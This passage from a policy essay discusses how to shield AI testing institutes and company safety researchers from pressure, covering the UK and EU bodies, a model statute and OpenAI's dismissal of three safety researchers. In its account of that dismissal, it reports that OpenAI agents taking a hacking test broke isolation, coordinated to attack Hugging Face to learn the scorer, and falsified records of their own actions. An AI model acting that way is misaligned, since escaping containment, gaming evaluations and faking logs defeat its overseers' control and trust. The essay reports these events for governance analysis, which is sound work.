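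The institute's budget is around $80 million a year. The British government plans departments' spending several years ahead, but no law reserves any of that money for the institute.

Companies give the UK AI Security Institute access to unreleased models by agreement. In September 2026, the White House interrupted that access by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, which is a sensible reason if a model can break into computer networks. Stan (2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

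The White House reversed the decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote that access returned after 17 days. A company can also decline to submit a model without much prompting. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had done so for the second time in a month.

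UK AISI publishes more than the American center does. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is becoming a regular publication, showed that the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The report makes no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister on November 29, 2026, and his office published the letter the next day, although no law required anyone to publish it.

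In 2024 the government was preparing a bill that would have made the institute more independent by turning it into an "arm's length" body, eWeek reported. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

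Two parliamentary committees want the government to go further. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce its decisions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

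### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is legally part of the European Commission, which chooses its head and can reassign its staff. The office's powers come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

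If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The company can challenge the fine before the European Court of Justice.

These powers are only four months old, so it is too early to know how the Commission will use them against a large company. A company could delay a European release to avoid a test. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies. If the Commission wants a trade agreement, it has some reason to be lenient with an American model.

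A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts provides a partial check on the Commission. Panel members must be independent of AI providers, publish their financial and other interests, and refuse instructions from anyone. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert. The alert allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't oblige it to.

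The Commission also selects the panel's members for two-year terms, which it can renew. Judges with renewable terms tended to favor whoever decided on their renewal. The effect is probably weaker for the panel, because most members have other jobs and would lose little by leaving, but a longer, nonrenewable term would remove the temptation with almost no downside.

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
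| Place in government | Cabinet Office | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Ministers' decisions | A Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Who can replace its head | Ministers and senior officials | The Commission |
| Access to models | By agreement | By legal demand, with fines for refusal |
| Publication of test results | Regular, but by choice | No general legal duty |
| Outside check | Questions from parliamentary committees | Scientific panel, European Parliament and courts |

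### Protections and their costs

Many governments already have an office that publishes unwelcome technical findings about public money. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, and an unfavourable forecast can ruin a chancellor's plans. Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda, economists at the International Monetary Fund, found in 2014 that fiscal councils with real independence and a prominent public role were associated with sounder budgets and better forecasts, though countries that already budget carefully may be more likely to create such councils.

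The chancellor chooses the chair of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee must agree to the appointment and to any dismissal. Sharing the powers to appoint and dismiss judges was associated with slightly more independent courts in authoritarian states, while the evidence from democracies was unclear. The governing party usually holds most of the committee's seats, so this protection may fail when party discipline is strong. Needing two bodies to agree can also leave a post empty for longer. An AI institute could reduce that risk by naming a deputy in advance to take over automatically.

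OBR chairs serve five years and can be reappointed once, which gives them a reason to please the chancellor toward the end of their first term. Britain's chief public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both houses of Parliament can end it early. The studies of American judges give some support to single terms. But ten years is a long time to keep a poor director in a field that changes as fast as AI. A seven-year term would still outlast any Parliament, since British elections are at most about five years apart.

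A government can also leave the director in place and cut the institute's funding. After Hungary's Fiscal Council criticized a new government's budget plans in 2010, the government withdrew nearly all of the council's funding and replaced the council with a much weaker body. A budget fixed for five years would make this harder, although a parliamentary majority could still change the law. In Britain, a commission of MPs reviews the public auditor's budget, so the Treasury doesn't control it alone. Nobody knows what AI testing will cost in five years, so the law should set a minimum budget that the legislature can add to, rather than a fixed amount.

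The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must publish at least two forecasts a year. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts and turned down the OBR's offer of a forecast to accompany them. The pound and the price of government bonds fell sharply. Both the tax cuts and the missing forecast worried investors. In 2024 Parliament passed a law requiring the OBR to make its own assessment if a government announces measures on that scale without asking for one. Requiring an AI institute to publish its test reports on a timetable would help in a similar way, because readers would notice if an expected report didn't appear.

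Deadlines can also lead to rushed work, and some findings would help attackers. UK AISI already has a practice that would help with rushed work. To save time and improve quality, it writes and approves its methods and a draft report before it receives a model, as it explained in its early lessons. The draft includes the kind of headline claims it expects to make. If it also lodged these plans with an outside body, nobody could drop an embarrassing test without the change being on record.

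The EU's power to demand access is the clearest remedy for the kind of interruption the British testers suffered, but testers need more than permission to use the model. UK AISI wants a version without safeguards, the ability to train it further, and a promise that the company won't record the testers' questions. It also wants regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, and its most in-depth tests take several weeks. A law can require most of this, but it can't make engineers helpful, and a company that resents the law may stop offering help beyond what it requires.

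A British access law would also have limited reach, because most firms that build the most advanced models are American or Chinese. Parliament could, however, make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If that condition had been in force in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between obeying British law and complying with a White House request. They might still have complied with the request, but they would have had a good reason to refuse it.

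The evidence for limiting staff moves between an institute and AI companies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted patents more readily to applicants represented by law firms that later hired the examiners. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had on average been tougher if they later joined private law firms, perhaps because toughness showed off their skills. An AI tester could impress a future employer by being either lenient or tough.

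American law bars a bank's senior government examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the government job. A similar rule would make recruitment harder for an AI institute that already pays less than companies do, so the institute should pay departing staff while they wait. If 15 testers a year left for AI companies and each received £100,000 for the year, the cost would be £1.5 million a year, or about 2.5% of a £60 million annual budget.

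Senior people may need stricter rules than testers. Matt Clifford, who chairs a British public research agency called ARIA and used to advise the prime minister on AI, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep the ARIA post. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts are too serious to solve by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

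The OBR also publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers and their advisers before each forecast. An AI institute could do the same for its contacts with ministers and companies. Nobody has measured whether such logs reduce pressure, and they may lead people to hold awkward conversations off the record. Still, an honest official could easily respond to an improper request by offering to write it down. The log would work badly if the institute's staff also worked for the prime minister, because there would be no meeting to record.

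### Testing by several countries' institutes

A finding is harder to suppress if several governments hold it. By November 2026 ten other countries had created bodies like UK AISI, and an international network of institutes had published three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues examined who did what in these exercises, which took place in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any exercise, though Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third.

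This division of labor weakens the protection, because if one institute runs all the tests, a government that controls it can change the result before anyone else sees it. Sharing tools can also spread errors. In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes best placed to notice had little control over the scoring. Joint testing would protect findings better if at least two institutes, under different governments, ran the most important tests separately and each had the right to publish.

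Governments can also leave joint testing. The United States didn't take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. Joint testing does little to protect foreign institutes' access to models, since the White House could ask American companies to withhold a model from all of them at once.

### A body that the industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and punishes violations. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

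Such a body could pay salaries closer to those of AI companies. It wouldn't depend on a legislature for money, and a president couldn't simply dismiss its staff. Compulsory membership would stop a company from leaving after a bad result, and fees would go into a common pool, much like the central fund in the Gujarat experiment.

The comparison is weak mainly because a frontier AI body would have far fewer members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them matter much to its budget. A frontier AI body might have five large members, each paying 20% of its budget, and those five would also employ most of the experts it needed. A company with that much influence could resist or delay new rules without threatening anyone.

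FINRA's arbitration service shows how companies can gain influence even under rules that look neutral. Investors and brokerage firms receive a random list of arbitrators and strike out the names they don't want. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 9,000 cases and found that an arbitrator who tended to favor the industry was 40% more likely to get a case than one who tended to favor consumers. Firms probably knew the arbitrators' records better than investors did. An AI body that assigned evaluators at random should therefore not let companies reject any of them.

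Private status doesn't keep politics out entirely either. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits private bodies' power over others. The president can probably now dismiss SEC commissioners at will. A FINRA-style body could do useful work on standards and routine checks, but a public institute would be better placed to test for dangers that involve secret information.

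### A model statute

The clauses below combine these protections. The periods are illustrative, since no study shows that seven years is better than six.

1. Status: The institute is a separate public body. Only a new law can change its name or duties, and promoting the AI industry is not one of them.
2. Appointment: A minister nominates the director from an independent panel's shortlist, and a cross-party committee of the legislature must agree.
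3. Removal: The director serves one seven-year term at a protected salary. The minister can dismiss the director only for serious misconduct or incapacity, after a hearing and with the committee's consent. The director stays in office until a court has ruled, and the institute pays the legal costs.
4. Vacancies: A deputy chosen in advance from the institute's senior staff takes over at once, and the minister has 90 days to nominate a successor.
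5. Money: The legislature sets a minimum budget for five years. It can add to the budget at any time.
6. Access: A company that sells a frontier model in the country must give the institute the model, a version without safeguards and technical help at least 30 days before release, or pay a large fine.
7. Publication: The institute publishes a summary of every evaluation within 60 days of the model's release. Ministers and companies can comment but can't change it. An independent reviewer with security clearance decides what must stay secret, and the committee sees the full version.
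8. Contacts: The institute publishes a record of its contacts with ministers, their advisers and AI companies every three months. Instructions count only if they are in writing.
9. Careers: Staff can't own shares in AI companies, test a former employer's models for two years or join a company they have tested for one year. The institute pays them while they wait.
10. Correction: Outside experts repeat a sample of tests each year. A company can appeal a finding to a separate panel, and the finding stays public during the appeal.
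11. Response: The government must reply publicly to each serious finding within 60 days, but it remains free to disagree.

The table applies these clauses to what reportedly happened at the American center. "Prevented" assumes that courts would enforce the statute.

| Reported pressure or weakness | Relevant clause | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The commerce secretary changed the center's name and mission | Status | Prevented without a new law |
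| The White House pushed out Collin Burns after four days | Appointment and removal | Prevented if he had formally taken office, otherwise exposed |
| Chris Fall resigned after about three months without a public explanation | None | Untouched |
| The acting director also ran the rest of NIST | Vacancies | Prevented |
| The budget stayed at $10 million | Money | Untouched, though a cut would be harder |
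| Companies could decline testing | Access | Prevented for models they sell in the country |
| The administration ordered the center to stop publishing | Publication | Prevented, or exposed by a missed deadline |
| The president gave classified testing to other agencies | None | Untouched |
| The administration restricted Anthropic's models with little regard for the center's tests | Response | Untouched, unless the institute had made a serious finding |
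| Staff reported informally to a White House office | Contacts | Exposed, if the staff recorded it |

The statute protects best against formal acts, such as a dismissal or an order not to publish, because a court or committee can see that somebody broke a rule. It protects much less against a small budget or a president who takes advice elsewhere. Its protection against informal requests falls in between, because the record of contacts depends on the honesty of people who may fear for their jobs. Extending the protection against dismissal to senior testers would help with this.

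In the United States, courts might strike down the removal clause, especially for a director who can fine companies. Congress could instead put the institute in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The president can't remove the head of the GAO, who serves a single 15-year term. But Congress can, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A GAO-style institute could therefore test models and publish the results, but an agency under the president's control would have to enforce access to the models.

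Britain has no such constitutional obstacle, but a government with a majority in Parliament could repeal the whole statute. It would have to defend the repeal in public, and the institute could keep publishing until the repeal took effect.

### Would an insulated institute lose influence?

An institute at arm's length from government might produce honest reports that nobody in power reads. UK AISI's present position gives it better access to people in power, and Leung's two jobs probably helped its findings reach the prime minister.

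The OBR's example suggests that an independent body can also gain influence when outsiders rely on its work. Investors rely on its forecasts, so government borrowing costs may rise if a chancellor ignores them. AI testers have no such market pressure behind them, but insurers, large customers and foreign regulators could come to rely on an institute's findings if they believed that no minister had edited them. The duty to respond would also help, because a minister would have to explain in public why the government was ignoring a warning.

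Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should rely less on privileged access and become more useful in other ways, such as by supporting British firms that test AI systems. The British government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Several other national institutes already use UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect. Supporting the testing firms would give the institute more allies, but it might then find it harder to expose poor work by firms it had helped. The model statute avoids that conflict by keeping the institute out of industry promotion, but the institute would lose some influence as a result.

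### Would it lose access to secrets?

Some tests need classified information. UK AISI has argued that government evaluators can better judge whether a model would help with an attack because they can draw on the state's knowledge of such threats. It works alongside government experts, including the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But intelligence agencies may share less with an institute that publishes on a timetable and is not controlled by a minister.

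Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees how the intelligence agencies use surveillance, shows that an independent body can work with secret information. The law requires the agencies to hand over the information the commissioner needs. Even with a similar legal right to documents, an insulated institute would probably lose some of the informal warnings that colleagues give each other. It could limit the loss by having a small team with security clearance work inside an intelligence agency, provided that the institute's director still decided what the institute concluded.

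### Who would hold it to account?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. The model statute fits this principle because the institute can't ban a model or tell ministers what to do. The regulator that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants would have much more power over companies, so elected politicians would have a stronger claim to control it. If one body did both the testing and the regulating, it would be harder to protect the testers from pressure without also freeing the regulator from democratic control.

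Ministers should still have some say in which dangers the institute studies, and the Bank of England offers a workable model. The chancellor sets the inflation target in a public letter, and the Bank sets interest rates to meet it. A minister could publish a yearly list of priority dangers and leave the choice of tests, models and conclusions to the institute. The institute should also be free to study dangers that aren't on the list, because a minister could otherwise hide a problem by leaving it off.

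Legislators can question an institute without having the power to dismiss its director on their own. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes how MPs heard in October 2026 from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from four large AI companies, and finally from UK AISI alongside senior government officials. An independent institute should appear separately, so that its staff don't have to contradict government officials sitting beside them.

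Protection from dismissal doesn't stop a director from taking responsibility for a serious mistake. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally put its budget forecast online before the chancellor had delivered her speech. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. The chancellor disliked some of the OBR's forecasts, so dismissing him might have looked like revenge. His resignation after a published investigation was easier to trust, though it also removed a chair whose forecasts she had disliked.

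## How could an AI company protect its own safety staff?

An AI company can usually dismiss a safety researcher without explaining itself to anyone outside, while a government that dismisses a protected official may have to defend the decision in court. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026, and the two sides give very different reasons.

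### From the Hugging Face investigation to the dismissals

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to hack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but those stuck on the impossible tasks found a way to leave one another messages and looked together for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications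 in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this work on OpenAI's premises. They originally had two days, but after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more complete records. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model time. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, excluded its own response to the incident from the investigation, and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. As in its earlier risk report, METR acknowledged that concern for its relations with companies had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

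Outsiders with so little time depend on employees to find the right data and explain it. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published its report on August 26. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

On September 1, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The company suspected the three researchers of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. That month, its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging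 app. Some of them had set messages to disappear. News of the dismissals came out on October 1.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and lost its trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

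The researchers say they were doing ordinary work. Korbak said the head of safety told him in person, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that board members and senior managers knew about this effort and that Balesni removed sensitive details from what he shared.

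OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of The Information's article.

OpenAI has not publicly described the information or conduct at issue, so outsiders can't check its account against the researchers'. OpenAI had let Greenblatt read highly sensitive records in August, but that doesn't settle the matter, because permission to study one incident wouldn't cover the design of a new model. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real rule, and a company may be quicker to punish the breach if that employee's work has caused it trouble.

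OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking what he said was a harmless planning document. In early 2026 it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that the company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. In every case the public has had to choose between the company's account and the employee's.

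### What the employer controls

An AI company controls a safety researcher's job, salary and access to information, and it often holds much of her wealth. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $2 million that become hers evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her after eighteen months, she loses $1.25 million. Her next employer will ask why she left, and if the company has accused her of mishandling secrets, she may be unable to defend herself without revealing secrets.

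Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could cost former employees shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after journalists revealed them. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

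AI companies do have secrets worth protecting. A few weeks before the October dismissals, an OpenAI engineer was under arrest on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. If any employee could disclose anything in the name of safety, so could a spy or a disgruntled engineer. Some leaks also harm safety. Korbak and colleagues write that the article about Astra undermined their attempt to stop companies from racing to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor.

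### Risk officers who answer to the board

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer than AI companies have. A bank's chief risk officer estimates how much the bank could lose and is supposed to object when its lenders and traders take too much risk. If the officer reports to a chief executive who wants faster growth, objecting is likely to hurt the officer's career.

Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told MPs in 2009 that its chief executive had dismissed him for warning that the bank was growing too fast. A sales manager replaced him. HBOS asked its auditor, KPMG, to investigate, and KPMG rejected his complaints. In 2008 HBOS came close to collapse and a rival bought it. The bank's near-collapse doesn't prove why Moore lost his job, but an investigator who didn't depend on HBOS for fees would have been easier to believe.

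Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that during the 2007–2008 crisis, American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses. Some of the benefit may come from the board's caution, though, since a cautious board might both empower its risk officer and avoid bad loans.

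A 2017 study by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin was less favorable. It followed 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those which appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new and complicated derivatives. They suggest that risk officers helped justify profitable gambles, and that other managers grew less careful once somebody else was responsible for risk. These results are fairly consistent with the two more favorable studies, because those looked at how much power the officer had, while Pernell and colleagues looked at whether the bank had a risk officer at all. An AI company that appoints a head of safety who has no power to resist the chief executive might take more risks.

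Under EU law, a large bank can't remove its head of risk management without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role, and the officer can go directly to the board. EU data protection law also forbids companies to dismiss or penalize a data protection officer for doing the job. The studies of the 2008 crisis offer some support for giving the head of risk a direct line to the board, though they don't test either rule.

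### Boeing engineers who worked for two masters

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing engineers approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, these engineers reported to Boeing managers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

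Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee, which published the survey figures, investigated how the aircraft had won approval. It found that engineers acting for the FAA had known about a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the flight-control software later involved in both crashes. They didn't tell the FAA, and no rule required them to. Boeing's managers and the FAA also made serious mistakes, so it's hard to tell from the crashes what effect pressure on the engineers had. But the survey is direct evidence that many people in this position felt pressured.

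In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers and created penalties for supervisors who interfere with them. Boeing also reorganized, and an expert panel reported in February 2024 that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but that they could still do so through salaries and furlough rankings.

Governments can't easily avoid relying on company engineers. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work of certifying aircraft itself. The US government's AI testing center is far too small to replace company testers, so AI companies' own staff will do most of the testing for some time.

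### What happens to people who report

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee alleged that they had been fired, forced to resign or given substantially different responsibilities. These were some of the biggest scandals of the time, so the whistleblowers probably suffered more than most. In a 2010 survey of American federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. Neither figure includes people who were too frightened to report anything.

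The law has often been little help to whistleblowers. Richard Moberly examined the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that reached an administrative judge. Some complaints were surely weak, but Moberly found that officials rejected many on legal grounds, for example because the act didn't cover the employee or the kind of wrongdoing.

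Companies may benefit from listening to employees who report problems. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million reports that employees made through internal hotlines, and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may be because employees at well-run companies are more willing to speak up, but the result is still evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of trouble.

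### Whistleblower law for AI staff

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

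An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. That rule suits cases where the company had mixed motives, which are likely to be common. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously and must update the board on these reports at least every quarter. The law doesn't cover contractors, or employees whose work isn't about safety incidents, such as an engineer who notices a danger while building something else. An older California law covers employees generally, but only if they report a suspected violation of a law or regulation.

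American federal law protects whistleblowers only in particular situations. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report fraud, so it covers a safety problem only if the company may have deceived investors about it. A separate rule forbids companies to stop anyone from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission, even through a confidentiality agreement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other legal violation. These laws give little protection to employees who report a dangerous practice that is legal.

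Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill that gap. As introduced, the bill covers contractors as well as employees. It also protects reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and trainees. An employer that penalizes someone who made a protected report has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. A person can also go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and it is unclear how far the directive would help a researcher who works in San Francisco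 under a California contract.

All these laws are written mainly for employees who warn a superior or an authority, which doesn't describe a private conversation with METR or Greenblatt. Korbak would probably count as a safety employee under SB 53, but METR isn't on the law's list of recipients for protected reports. Balesni's discussions with board members and executives might qualify if he told them of a specific and substantial danger, but a general argument for readable models probably wouldn't. The law does almost nothing to protect contact with outsiders before anyone has found a danger serious enough to report, which is when much of a safety researcher's most useful contact happens.

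### Who inside the company can say no?

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee would make recommendations and that Altman would lead it, weeks after he had dismantled the company's previous safety team. Altman left the committee that September, and the committee gained the power to delay a release.

The committee took its present form under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed to restructure its business. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. The committee can require safety measures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards.

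The committee's power to stop a release is strong on paper. To use it, the committee would have to hold back a product that customers and investors are waiting for, relying on information that comes mostly from the company's managers and safety staff. If employees learn that speaking candidly is dangerous, the committee may never hear of a reason to stop the release. The published terms do not give it a vote on dismissing those employees. The three researchers wrote to the committee a week after losing their jobs, complaining of rumors about a memo to the board that nobody had ever raised with them.

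The letter also went to the Safety Advisory Group, employees who review the evidence on a model's dangers and recommend what to do. Managers make the decision, so the group can't block anything by itself.

Anthropic has a different arrangement, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. The company designed the arrangement so that, over time, they could elect a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, so executives can't replace a trustee they disagree with. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain actions that would significantly change the company.

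The trustees have no direct vote on releasing a model or dismissing a researcher. They can influence those decisions through the directors they elect, who could replace the chief executive if they held a majority and were willing to act. The trust therefore has considerable power in a crisis but little in an ordinary personnel dispute. Anthropic has also said that a large enough supermajority of its other shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. This lets the shareholders fix the arrangement if it fails, but it also makes the trust's independence depend partly on investors whose money the trust might put at risk.

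Neither company has a body that is both separate from management and required to hear from an employee before that employee leaves the company. Adding this requirement would be cheaper than creating a new body, and it would help the committee or trust use the powers it already has.

### A design for protecting safety staff

A company could start by promising, in its bylaws and in each person's employment contract, not to dismiss senior safety staff without the consent of a committee independent of management. "Senior" should include everyone who leads a dangerous-capability test, signs a safety assessment or acts as the contact for an outside evaluator, not only the head of the department. Wang was a program manager, and Korbak mattered because he was the person METR talked to.

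The same rule has to apply to demotions, transfers, layoffs and the closure of a team. Otherwise managers could dissolve the team, much as OpenAI did in 2024, or move a critic out of safety work. The committee would need to approve a reorganization only if it removed a protected person from safety work against their will.

The company must still be able to act fast against a suspected thief. It could cut off the person's access to its systems the same day, while continuing to pay them. Within five working days, it would give them a written statement of which rule they allegedly broke, when, and what information was involved. They would have a week to respond, with help from a company-paid lawyer who can see the confidential evidence. The committee would then have two weeks to decide. It would consider whether the breach was real and serious, and whether the company had treated employees outside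 safety the same way for similar conduct.

Three members would be enough, and none should be an executive or shareholder of the company. At least one, perhaps a retired judge, should have had no part in approving the company's models, because a board member who voted for a release may dislike the researcher who argued against it. Anyone who took part in the events would have to step aside. In Balesni's case, that could include the board members who knew about his work with other companies, and they would be witnesses instead.

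Safety staff shouldn't receive bonuses for releasing a model on time, but owning company shares creates a similar incentive. If a researcher holds $3 million in shares, an honest report that delays a launch and lowers the share price by 4% costs her $120,000. The company could pay new safety staff the same total amount in cash or in a broad investment fund, and let existing staff exchange their shares. Some would refuse, because AI shares have made many people rich. The company could at least offer the choice and disclose how much company stock each person who signs a safety report owns. The committee, not the researcher's manager, should approve any below-average raise for protected staff, since Boeing's experience suggests that managers will otherwise keep this way of pressuring them.

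Written rules on disclosure would do the most to prevent a dispute like October's. The researchers say OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and they asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The table gives example rules.

| Information | Evaluator under contract | Other outside safety researchers | Staff at other AI companies |
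|---|---|---|---|
| Published results and general research ideas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
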